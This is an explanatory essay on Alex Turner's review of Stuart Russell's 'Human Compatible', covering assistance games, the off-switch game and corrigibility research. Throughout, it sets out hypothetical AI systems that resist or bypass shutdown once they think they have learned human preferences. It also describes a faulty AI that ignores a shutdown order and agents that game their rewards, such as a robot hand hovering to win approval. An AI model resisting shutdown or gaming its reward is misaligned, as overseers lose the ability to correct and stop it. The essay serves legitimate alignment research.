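# Alex Turner's review of Stuart Russell's "Human Compatible"

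## What did Russell propose, and what did Turner make of it?

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which Viking published on 8 October 2019, is about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell, a computer scientist, thinks designers should stop giving machines fixed goals and instead build machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from how people behave. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, responded with *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019) on LessWrong, a forum where many people in that field write. GreaterWrong (2019), a mirror of the site, dates the post to 10 October. Turner liked the book's account of the danger much more than its proposed remedy.

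Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The Bennett School's short biography, *Stuart Russell*, also lists his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures and his directorship of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Turner had worked at that centre for the previous two summers, so he knew its research first-hand, but he says he did not know Russell's own thinking. He later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and *Alex Turner*, a profile by the alignment research training programme MATS, credits him with a set of theorems about power-seeking in AI.

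### The case against fixed objectives

Russell argues that most AI research follows what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine looks for actions that should achieve it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he points out that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, with a cost function to minimise or a utility to maximise. The standard model works well in chess, where winning is easy to define, but elsewhere people leave things out of the objective. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again forever.

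An incomplete instruction is a nuisance in a weak machine but dangerous in a very capable one, because nearly any fixed objective gives the machine reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering, since it can't finish the job if somebody switches it off. Researchers call these aims instrumental subgoals. The argument requires only that the machine is competent and its instructions are incomplete, not that it is conscious or malicious.

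Russell also gives the present-day example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They maximise clicks, and he says they do this partly by changing users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The support for this looks thin. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he cites a magazine article he co-wrote for the claim, and says only that the effect may contribute to polarisation. His general argument does not depend on this example, though.

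Russell argues that AI researchers took a definition of intelligence that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and applied it to machines, which are not. He offers three principles in its place, which he intends as guidance for designers rather than rules to program into machines.

1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the outset it does not know what those preferences are.
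3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from what people do.

"Preferences" covers anything a person might care about, however far in the future. "Behaviour" is nearly as broad, and includes commands, permissions, failures to act and the institutions people have built. The second principle is the unusual one. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be certain of the state of the world or of what its actions will do, but Russell says they kept assuming that it knew its objective perfectly.

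### The assistance game

In the formal version, a reward is a number that scores what happens at one step, and agents act to make their total reward large. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and a rational chooser takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, and updating means revising them as evidence comes in. Turner uses the phrase "reward uncertainty" for Russell's approach, in which an AI is uncertain how much people value outcomes and reduces that uncertainty by observing people.

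Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Russell now calls an assistance game. The two players are a human and a robot, and a parameter $\theta$ fixes what the human cares about. She knows $\theta$, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and $\theta$. So the robot is maximising her reward from the first move without having been told what it is.

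In the paper's example, a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot goes second and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. Suppose it expects her to make two staples only when $\theta$ is below 1/3. After she makes two staples, the robot spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 1/3, and its best move is to act on the average, 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15. The robot therefore makes 90 staples, although it still does not know $\theta$.

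Someone whose $\theta$ is 0.49 slightly prefers staples. If she thought only of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her against 1.00 for one of each. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better to give up the 0.02 and teach the robot about her preferences. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this teaching, because it infers someone's reward by watching her act as though no machine were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting like a solitary expert is the wrong way to teach in some of these games.

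The basic model requires the human to know $\theta$ exactly. Calculating the best pair of strategies also assumes that a designer can program both players to follow a plan, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Later versions allow for people who make mistakes or do not know their own preferences.

Russell's main aim in all this is corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. The term comes from work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and three co-authors called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents by default have an incentive to resist. They examined several ways of building such a system and found none that met all their requirements.

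Russell expects a machine that is uncertain about its objective to be corrigible. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective while off. A machine whose only objective is to serve a person, but which is unsure how, can learn from her decision to switch it off, because the decision is evidence that what it was about to do was worse for her than doing nothing. Russell and his colleagues worked this out in a one-round model called the off-switch game. He adds a condition that is important to Turner's objection. If the machine can get no more evidence about its objective, it can average over its uncertainty and act as if the objective were fixed. Russell's machines differ from standard ones because they keep getting information from people while they run.

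### Turner's review

Turner starts with what he liked. Judea Pearl and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, had endorsed the book, and he wanted to see how Russell had won them over. He praises Russell for carefully rebutting the common reasons for dismissing the risk in a way that makes it easy for readers to change their minds, though he wishes Russell had been "a little less sassy" with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He thinks even more highly of the parts that train readers to work out for themselves how a given fixed objective would go wrong. He also singles out the explanations of instrumental subgoals and of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, writing that "these bits are so, so good."

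In Turner's summary of the research agenda, Russell's AI would be uncertain about its reward function, in some extension of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and would use what science knows about human irrationality. It would add up the preferences of everyone on the planet, giving less weight to people whose beliefs fit reality badly and perhaps less weight to envy. Envy is relevant because people value positional goods for having more of them than their neighbours, so no machine can supply them to everybody.

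People's preferences also change. Russell later asked whether a machine should help the 2022 or the 2035 version of a person, and he worried that it might nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Turner wonders whether the AI would have to learn people's preferences about how their preferences should change.

Turner also reads Russell as imagining many agents, each working for its owner while being considerate of others. The book shows how hard that balance is. If Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, an assistant loyal only to her might arrange for Ivan to be even later. An assistant that counted everyone's welfare equally might leave to help people in Somalia who need it more, and then nobody would buy one.

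Turner sets all of this aside and discusses one irrational human and one robot. This is a fair test of the proposal, since a scheme that fails there is unlikely to work for eight billion people. But Turner therefore doesn't argue for or against Russell on questions that Russell lists as open.

Turner has three complaints about the small case. First, an AI that has learned all it can about a person's preferences has no further reason to defer to her, and Turner does not see how Russell's scheme addresses this, even when the AI's model of her is sound. Second, the scheme needs "component after component" to be right enough, including an account of how people err, a way to work out what they believe, and a way to pick out the human whose preferences count. Third, he thinks other designs would tolerate such errors better. His example is an approval-directed agent, which does whatever it predicts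 a person would rate highest after long thought.

Much of the argument is in two passages that Turner quotes. In one, Yudkowsky describes the deference problem, in which an AI that has "fully updated" goes on to optimise its target directly. Turner's comment is milder, granting that Russell has part of an answer and that if the AI really can extract the true preferences, "maybe this is fine?" In the other, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes an agent called Arthur, who acts on the ratings he expects from a human called Hugh. Turner is bolder about this passage, and says that errors in predicting approval "almost certainly" would not turn the agent against human interests.

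Turner hedged his objections heavily. He said he had opened the book only the day before. He was responding to a popular book rather than a technical paper, and he suspected that Russell had "more to say here that didn't make it onto the printed page". He said it would be silly to answer a research agenda with a list of unsolved problems, since the research is meant to solve them, and that he was worried about how sensitive the framework is to errors in its parts. When a commenter doubted that approval-directed agents were much more robust, he replied that he had only begun to read Christiano's work and held these opinions lightly. Years later he added a note above the review saying that it treats reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, which he had come to consider a serious misconception about how training works. These caveats don't refute his objections, but they are a reason to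 read them as questions for Russell rather than a verdict. He concluded that both specialists and the public should read the book, and that it would be a key tool for outreach.

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's centre, devoted the 19 October 2019 issue of his alignment research newsletter to the book and linked Turner's review as further reading. Shah agreed with much of the book, above all with the move from machines that achieve their own objectives to machines that achieve ours. He disagreed mainly about how people will come to build powerful AI, which Turner hardly discusses. Russell expected that it would take several conceptual breakthroughs. Shah could imagine learning alone being enough, and progress since then has fit his view better, since it has come mostly from training very large networks. This also matters for safety, because a trained network may end up with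 aims that its designers never chose, so specifying the right objective does not settle what the system will do. Russell writes that "we would be toast" if the task were to control a machine that nobody understands, and he gives that problem a single paragraph.

Shah, like Turner, thought it extremely hard to get a fully correct model of how human preferences produce behaviour. But he thought people might be able to fix mistakes in the model as they turned up, if reward uncertainty kept the machine from resisting shutdown. He was not sure that this would be enough. Turner had a more basic worry, that the machine might start resisting shutdown once it had finished learning.

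## Would an AI that is unsure what people want let them switch it off?

In the simplest model, an AI that is unsure what a person wants would let her switch it off, provided that it trusts her judgement and has no other way to find out what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved this for one robot, one human and one decision. Turner worries about the second condition, because a capable AI would have many other ways to find out.

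### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows this value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting her, which is worth $U_a$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead, which is worth $U_a$, or switches it off, which is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to maximise her utility, so these payoffs are the same for both of them.

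Its incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\,0\}$$

Here $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the robot's beliefs. A rational human allows the action when $U_a$ is at least zero and stops it otherwise. By Theorem 1, $\Delta$ is never negative with such a human, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the standard proof that free information can't hurt a decision-maker, since the robot learns from her choice whether $U_a$ is positive.

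Suppose, for example, that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a rational human is worth 8 on average, because she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so $\Delta$ is 8 − 4 = 4.

The robot's incentive to wait vanishes as it becomes certain. If the chance of the bad outcome falls to 1%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so $\Delta$ is only 0.2. If the chance falls to zero, both are worth 10, so the robot has no reason to either consult or resist a perfectly rational human.

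People make mistakes, though. Suppose the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8, which is still more than 4. The robot would stop waiting if her error rate rose above one third, or if it stayed at 10% and the robot became more than about 95% sure that the action was good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where the robot has no uncertainty, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler, alone, to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

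They also work out the trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about $U_a$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The term $\dot\pi$ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is the value of her judgement, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if a random event, such as a lightning strike, triggered the switch.

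Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it very unsure about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to do, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The theorem also assumes the AI is already trying to maximise a human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to do that is itself a difficult open problem.

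### Learning first and then acting

Turner says that even if designers build the system without errors, such as a prior that excludes the truth, the AI could work out the human's whole policy (what she would do in every situation), update on it, and stop accepting correction.

The illustration can include this if the robot has a fourth option of avoiding the switch, learning the truth at a loss of $c$, and then either acting or switching itself off. This option is worth $8 - c$. If the human errs with probability $e$, waiting is worth $8 - 12e$, so avoiding the switch beats waiting whenever $c$ is less than $12e$. For the human who errs 10% of the time, that means $c$ below 1.2. If she never errs, avoiding the switch can't beat waiting, because waiting is already worth 8.

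In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They concede in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

But in this example the robot's resistance is good for the human, who gets $8 - c$ instead of 6.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a similar result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders. So Turner was right to add that perhaps nothing is wrong if the AI can extract the true preferences. To show that the resistance is dangerous, one has to explain how the AI could finish learning and still be wrong.

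Yudkowsky's argument, which Turner quotes, does try to explain this. He imagines an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is correct. It believes that people tend to bring about outcomes that are good according to the correct function, and no single outcome is nearly best on all three. The AI starts optimising mainly for the first function, then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It takes this as evidence against the first function, but can't tell which of the other two is correct.

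Suppose optimising the correct function scores 100 and optimising the wrong one scores 0. Guessing between the two remaining functions scores 50 on average, as does splitting resources evenly between them. If the AI expects people to score 60 without it, it should let them switch it off. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains the same reasoning with coloured paperclips and staples in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He adds that when the AI is considering a million possible functions rather than two, shutdown is the better choice even if people would achieve very little without it.

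Yudkowsky replies that the AI could instead stay on, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimise that one itself. This is worth 100 minus the value lost while learning, so it beats shutdown unless that loss is more than 40. If the AI is much more capable than people, it would expect to lose little while learning, and to do better than they could on any of the three functions.

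Even before the AI has learned anything, it has a reason to resist shutdown if it can predict that it will be able to learn and then act, since shutdown now would prevent both. This is the most worrying part of the argument, because it means that people can't count on a safe early period in which the AI is still unsure and therefore obedient.

Yudkowsky also looks at ways to block the extra option. Designers could make the AI believe that it can learn nothing more from watching people, but then it would also learn nothing from seeing them reach for the switch, and would have no reason to defer. Russell accepts that an AI will act as if its objective were fixed if it believes that no evidence of any kind can settle what people want.

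None of this would be harmful if the AI ended up with the right function. Yudkowsky expects it to end up with a wrong one, because nobody knows how to write down a prior and a learning rule that would let an AI reliably learn what people value by observing them. He adds that an AI with a flawed learning rule would resist having it repaired, for the same reason that an AI with a fixed objective resists changes to that objective.

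### Russell's reply

Alexander sent his account of the argument to both sides and published their answers. His main example is an AI that cares about people's favourite colour but has otherwise badly misunderstood them. It asks them what the colour is, then kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips in that colour.

Russell objected that this AI is completely certain of something terrible. He said this could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except a universe full of paperclips in one of three colours, and everyone already agrees that an AI with a fixed, known objective won't want people to switch it off. An AI with a broad prior would gradually approach the truth, and meanwhile it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it expects that no further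 evidence will be worth the effort of collecting, and it can predict when that will happen.

Russell then applied the off-switch theorem to the extra option of staying on and continuing to observe. He argued that this plan is the action in the game, so the AI should announce it and let people veto it. The AI would skip this step only if it already knew what they would decide, in which case it would be indifferent. He also asked what the problem would be if the plan were guaranteed to be harmless.

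This is a good reply, but it depends on the same condition as the original theorem. The AI accepts the veto because it thinks that a person who says no has seen that the plan is bad for her. If its prior rules out what she actually values, it will settle on a wrong idea of her values and see her sensible objections as mistakes, even if she is perfectly rational about her own interests. In the earlier illustration, it will assign her a high error rate $e$, and avoiding her will seem worthwhile even when learning takes a lot of resources.

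Russell also argued that small errors would be tolerable. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that differs by 0.1%, so that people get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably do far better than they could alone. This is true, but he defines the size of the error by how well things turn out, and the disagreement is over whether an error that looks small beforehand would turn out well. Yudkowsky thinks that any rule people currently know how to state would produce something so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything of value. Neither gave evidence about how large the errors would be in practice.

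Alexander didn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thought the answer depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. He wrote that Russell's points make sense if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's make sense if it can.

Ivan Vendrov had defended reward uncertainty on LessWrong along similar lines. He pointed out that the AI in Yudkowsky's example assigns no probability to the true human utility function. Suppose that function were one of the three. If the AI is then right that shutdown would be bad, people should not want the shutdown, and if it is wrong, it has made the kind of error that more capable systems should make less often. Vendrov worried that developers might select AIs for effective action more than for accurate beliefs. He concluded that the deference problem combines a bad prior with the competitive disadvantage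 of keeping beliefs accurate, and he stressed that this did not make reward uncertainty a promising approach overall.

Christiano replied that Vendrov's assumption removes the reason people wanted corrigibility. Many researchers think it is extremely hard to build a learning procedure that gives the right answer even with unlimited data. They hoped that an AI that accepts correction would spare them from building one. The deference argument shows that reward uncertainty can't spare them this, because reward uncertainty works in the end only if the learning procedure was right all along. Vendrov found this helpful and said that any remaining disagreement was perhaps only about how to explain the problem to newcomers.

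From talking with Russell, Christiano understood him to accept that inferring people's goals might be too hard in the limit, but to hope that cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that the current best guess would always be good enough. Christiano thought this was mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. He also thought that uncertainty about human preferences was very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, since people obviously don't want to die.

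Alexander's crux settles most of the question of harm, but not whether people can switch the AI off. If the true preferences are in the prior and the AI learns them, its refusal to shut down does people little harm and may help them. Yudkowsky told Russell that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to stop, but that still wouldn't let anyone stop it. People can't easily tell this AI from one that has learned the wrong thing, because both are confident and resist being shut down. So Turner's concession that the refusal may be fine is reassuring only to someone who has other grounds for thinking the learning worked.

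An AI might also accept shutdown because it has learned that people want to be able to switch off their machines even when the machine disagrees. Most people presumably do want this, and Christiano thought it plausible that an AI could learn it directly. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that nobody can predict resistance without knowing all of an AI's goals and how it weighs them, since staying on may serve one goal while the AI also cares about respecting people's preferences. This weakens the claim that AIs would resist shutdown by default, but it gives little support to Russell's theorem, because the AI would be deferring to a preference it is sure about.

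### When the AI knows things the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption and lets each player see only part of the situation. It keeps several other generous assumptions: the human is rational, both players want the same thing, they play one round, both know the rules, and asking her carries no penalty. The paper credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original result depends on the last of these. In the earlier illustration, a robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.2 by waiting, so it would act without asking if the delay reduced the payoff by more than that.

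In the paper's main example, an AI has some code that is meant to delete files on a human's computer. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of operating system version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
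| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for the human's decision, her best plan is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best joint plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 7/4. She makes the same choices under both plans. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3. She would have refused it because she can't tell it from the modern code that would crash her computer. Legacy code runs on version 2.0 under both plans, but under the second she has no chance to stop it.

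Garber and colleagues also prove, as general results, that an AI can always wait without losing anything if the human knows everything it knows, and that it can do equally well by never waiting if it knows everything the human knows. The second result is close to a formal version of Turner's objection. In the original game, the AI had reason to consult the human because only she knew her preferences, so an AI that has learned them no longer needs to ask.

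Garber and colleagues give examples in which telling the human more, or the AI less, makes the AI wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking. Letting the AI send messages can also make it wait less often. In some of Garber and colleagues' games, one extra possible message changes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. The problem goes away if the AI can pass on everything it has seen. It can then always wait, and in the file example the average payoff rises to 2.

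These plans are by definition the best ones for the human, as measured by the payoff function. Garber and colleagues argue that this function may leave out some of what she cares about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff may be harming her. They don't know how often cases like theirs would come up in practice. Still, their AI sometimes bypasses her even though it has no false beliefs or bad goals, so correct learning is not enough to guarantee that people keep control.

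### Rewarding deference directly

Some researchers have stopped trying to derive deference from uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate utilities. The first rewards it for waiting for approval and penalises it for acting alone or switching itself off. The next three cover keeping the switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects. The last covers usefulness, and is weighted so that it can never outweigh the other four. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game with private information, the AI's best policy is to wait whenever it can, regardless of what each side knows and even if the human makes mistakes.

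*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to Russell and treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. The human sends a shutdown command along with her preferences, and the model requires her ranking of outcomes to be independent of whether she wants the robot on or off. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which the AI has no preference between shorter and longer runs. This proposal does not require uncertainty about objectives.

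Direct rewards can reduce the human's payoff. In the file example, an AI that always waits and can't tell the human about the code earns her 1 instead of 7/4. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and argues that people should know how likely resistance is before they accept one. Nayebi proves that an AI can meet the standard conditions for corrigibility and still leave people worse off. To show that his design benefits them, he has to assume that the human switches the AI off whenever stopping looks better than continuing, and that shutdown is not itself harmful on average. He also proves that no general procedure can tell whether an AI that attackers have altered will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

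Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds, to utilities that the AI has learned imperfectly, and to AIs that create other AIs. The chance of a violation then stays below a limit that depends on the size of the errors. But the theorem requires every safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is how much the AI values each round compared with the one before, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the last one scaled by the largest possible task payoff. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/9. The proof therefore covers only AIs that care very little about the future, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's argument resists shutdown today because of what it expects to do later.

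## How much must designers get right for the proposal to work?

Russell's proposal needs at least five components to be roughly right at once. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, Turner calls his concern about this "structural". He isn't necessarily worried about any one component on its own. Between them, his review and the work it links to give this list:

- A prior that includes the truth. Realizability is the assumption that the true human preferences are among the possibilities the AI considers.
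- The right features, meaning the aspects of the world that the AI can treat as mattering to people.
- A mistake model, which is an account of how people's behaviour departs from their preferences.
- A model of what people believe, since someone who drives the wrong way may only have an old map.
- A pointer to the human whose preferences count.

If each of the five components independently had a 90% chance of being good enough, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were. The 90% figure is made up, and designers might be able to repair a bad component later. How much they must get right at the start therefore depends a lot on whether the AI would let them make repairs, and on how much harm one error does in the meantime.

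### Finding the human

Turner's own example of something designers must get right is the pointer, which picks out the person Russell's AI serves within the AI's model of the world. He doesn't worry that the model will be crude, because an AI that pursues reward benefits from predicting the world well, so its model should keep improving without special effort by designers. But better prediction doesn't supply the pointer. An accurate model forecasts what the AI will observe, and nothing in those observations marks one part of the model as the person whose preferences count.

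Designers have to mark it themselves before the AI is running, when its model doesn't exist yet. The model that forms later may not divide up the world as they do. They could fix the model's structure in advance, but the AI might then have a reason to change it to predict better.

Suppose a household assistant knows its owner mainly through messages from her account. Her son sometimes uses the account, and her phone autocompletes many of her sentences. A model that treats the account as a single agent might predict the messages about as well as one that separates the owner, her son and the phone. If the pointer lands on the account, the AI will infer a single set of preferences from all the messages and pursue those. Nobody might notice for a while, because the blended preferences would match the owner's on most everyday requests. But they could diverge from hers when a very capable AI extrapolated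 them to situations she had never faced. Turner thought an error of this sort "could easily end in tragedy" and doubted that the problem had a clean solution.

Yudkowsky similarly says in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that people can train a system to make a webcam image look a certain way, but don't know how to direct it at the actual paperclips in front of the webcam.

The same issue came up in the comments under Shah's newsletter. Shah had written that once an AI with correct beliefs about its reward had nothing left to learn, it would know that people don't like to be killed. A reader replied that the AI might describe the world without "human" or "killed" as natural categories, and predict just as well while assigning the wrong values to the person. Shah said he would count this as an incorrect belief about the reward. The reader was wary of the word "incorrect",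 because it might lead people to expect that a sensible prior and plenty of data would fix the problem. Shah's definition is reasonable, but the reader's warning is more useful to a designer, because more observation won't correct an error that never causes a failed prediction.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even if the AI finds the right person, her behaviour alone doesn't reveal what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour is then $p(R)$.

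Someone who always orders tea when a café offers tea and coffee may prefer tea and choose what she prefers, or she may prefer coffee and reliably choose what she likes less. Both accounts predict that she will order tea on every visit, but a robot trying to bring her the drink she prefers should bring tea if the first is true and coffee if the second is. The second account is written $(-p, -R)$, with both the planner $p$ and the reward $R$ reversed. She might also have no preference and order tea out of habit.

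Watching her for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and every possible reward function still fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Choosing the simplest explanation, which they define as the one produced by the shortest computer program, doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the result is about as simple as the original. The habit account is close to the simplest possible, because it needs only a description of her behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, since it also has to specify the size of each bias and why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

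Designers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody is making a mistake. The result doesn't defeat Russell's proposal, since he wants to build in what science knows about human irrationality. But it qualifies his third principle, because behaviour is informative about preferences only after someone supplies assumptions that behaviour can't test.

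A poor choice of assumptions can be harmful. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people are rational apart from random mistakes did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see the larger one further away. A robot that assumes she can see both infers that the small reward must be almost as good.

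Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a mistake model has to be. Their first theorem is discouraging. When actions vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and whose preferences the AI gets badly wrong. This human is contrived, though, because she departs from the model at exactly the actions that the AI happened to record. Their second theorem rules her out with a smoothness condition, which roughly means that people don't turn away from an option as it becomes more valuable to them. It then limits the average error:

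$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred preferences $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed model of behaviour $\tilde\pi$ is from the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$, and $c$ is a constant from the smoothness condition. Halving $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ halves the upper limit on the squared distance.

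This result is good support for Russell's hope, as reported by Christiano, that cognitive science can keep pace with AI. If the condition holds, every improvement in the science tightens the guarantee. Hong and colleagues found that many common biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that doesn't. They assume that the data single out one reward function, which Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour alone can't do. Hong and colleagues also point out that a small error about preferences can cause a large loss in some environments, so the theorem limits the error but not the resulting harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which works out which errors several standard models tolerate, concludes that nobody will realistically remove all the ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

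One way to get the extra information is to watch people do tasks whose rewards are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on such examples to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a hand-written model of people's mistakes. This looks sensible for ordinary tasks, but it is harder to see where the examples would come from for the preferences that matter most, since nobody can write those down.

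The AI needs a separate model of what people believe about its behavior. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand that earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. If the AI knew what the evaluators believed, it could infer that they were approving of grasping. Lang and Forré show that this kind of correction fully recovers a person's values when her beliefs vary enough. If she always believes that a job was either both quick and careful or neither, her ratings show only how much she values the two together, and the AI can't tell what she would think of a job that was careful but slow. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, but they prove that a looser model can be enough if its features translate into hers in the right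 way. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### When one component is wrong

Turner's review links to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which gives a worked example of how much damage one error can do. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. The human's parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only she knows which. The AI has the right formula in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a programmer has made a sign error and the AI calculates $2+52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54.

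Both of those numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. That action loses 50 if $\theta$ is 1. There is a 5% chance that the AI is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases yield at most 2 each, adding at most 1.9, so the expected value is at most 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, once the AI has started down the risky path. The faulty AI ignores the order. It treats the order as evidence about $\theta$, as Russell intended, but under its formula the risky path is worth at least 2 for either value of $\theta$, so no evidence about $\theta$ could make stopping look better. The AI doesn't consider that the formula might be wrong. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it requires the AI to reason from correct beliefs.

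Programmers could instead hard-code the AI to shut down on command. The human can then tell it to take the safe action, and shut it down if it takes the risky path anyway. She gets 1 from a sound AI and 0 from a faulty one, which averages 0.9.

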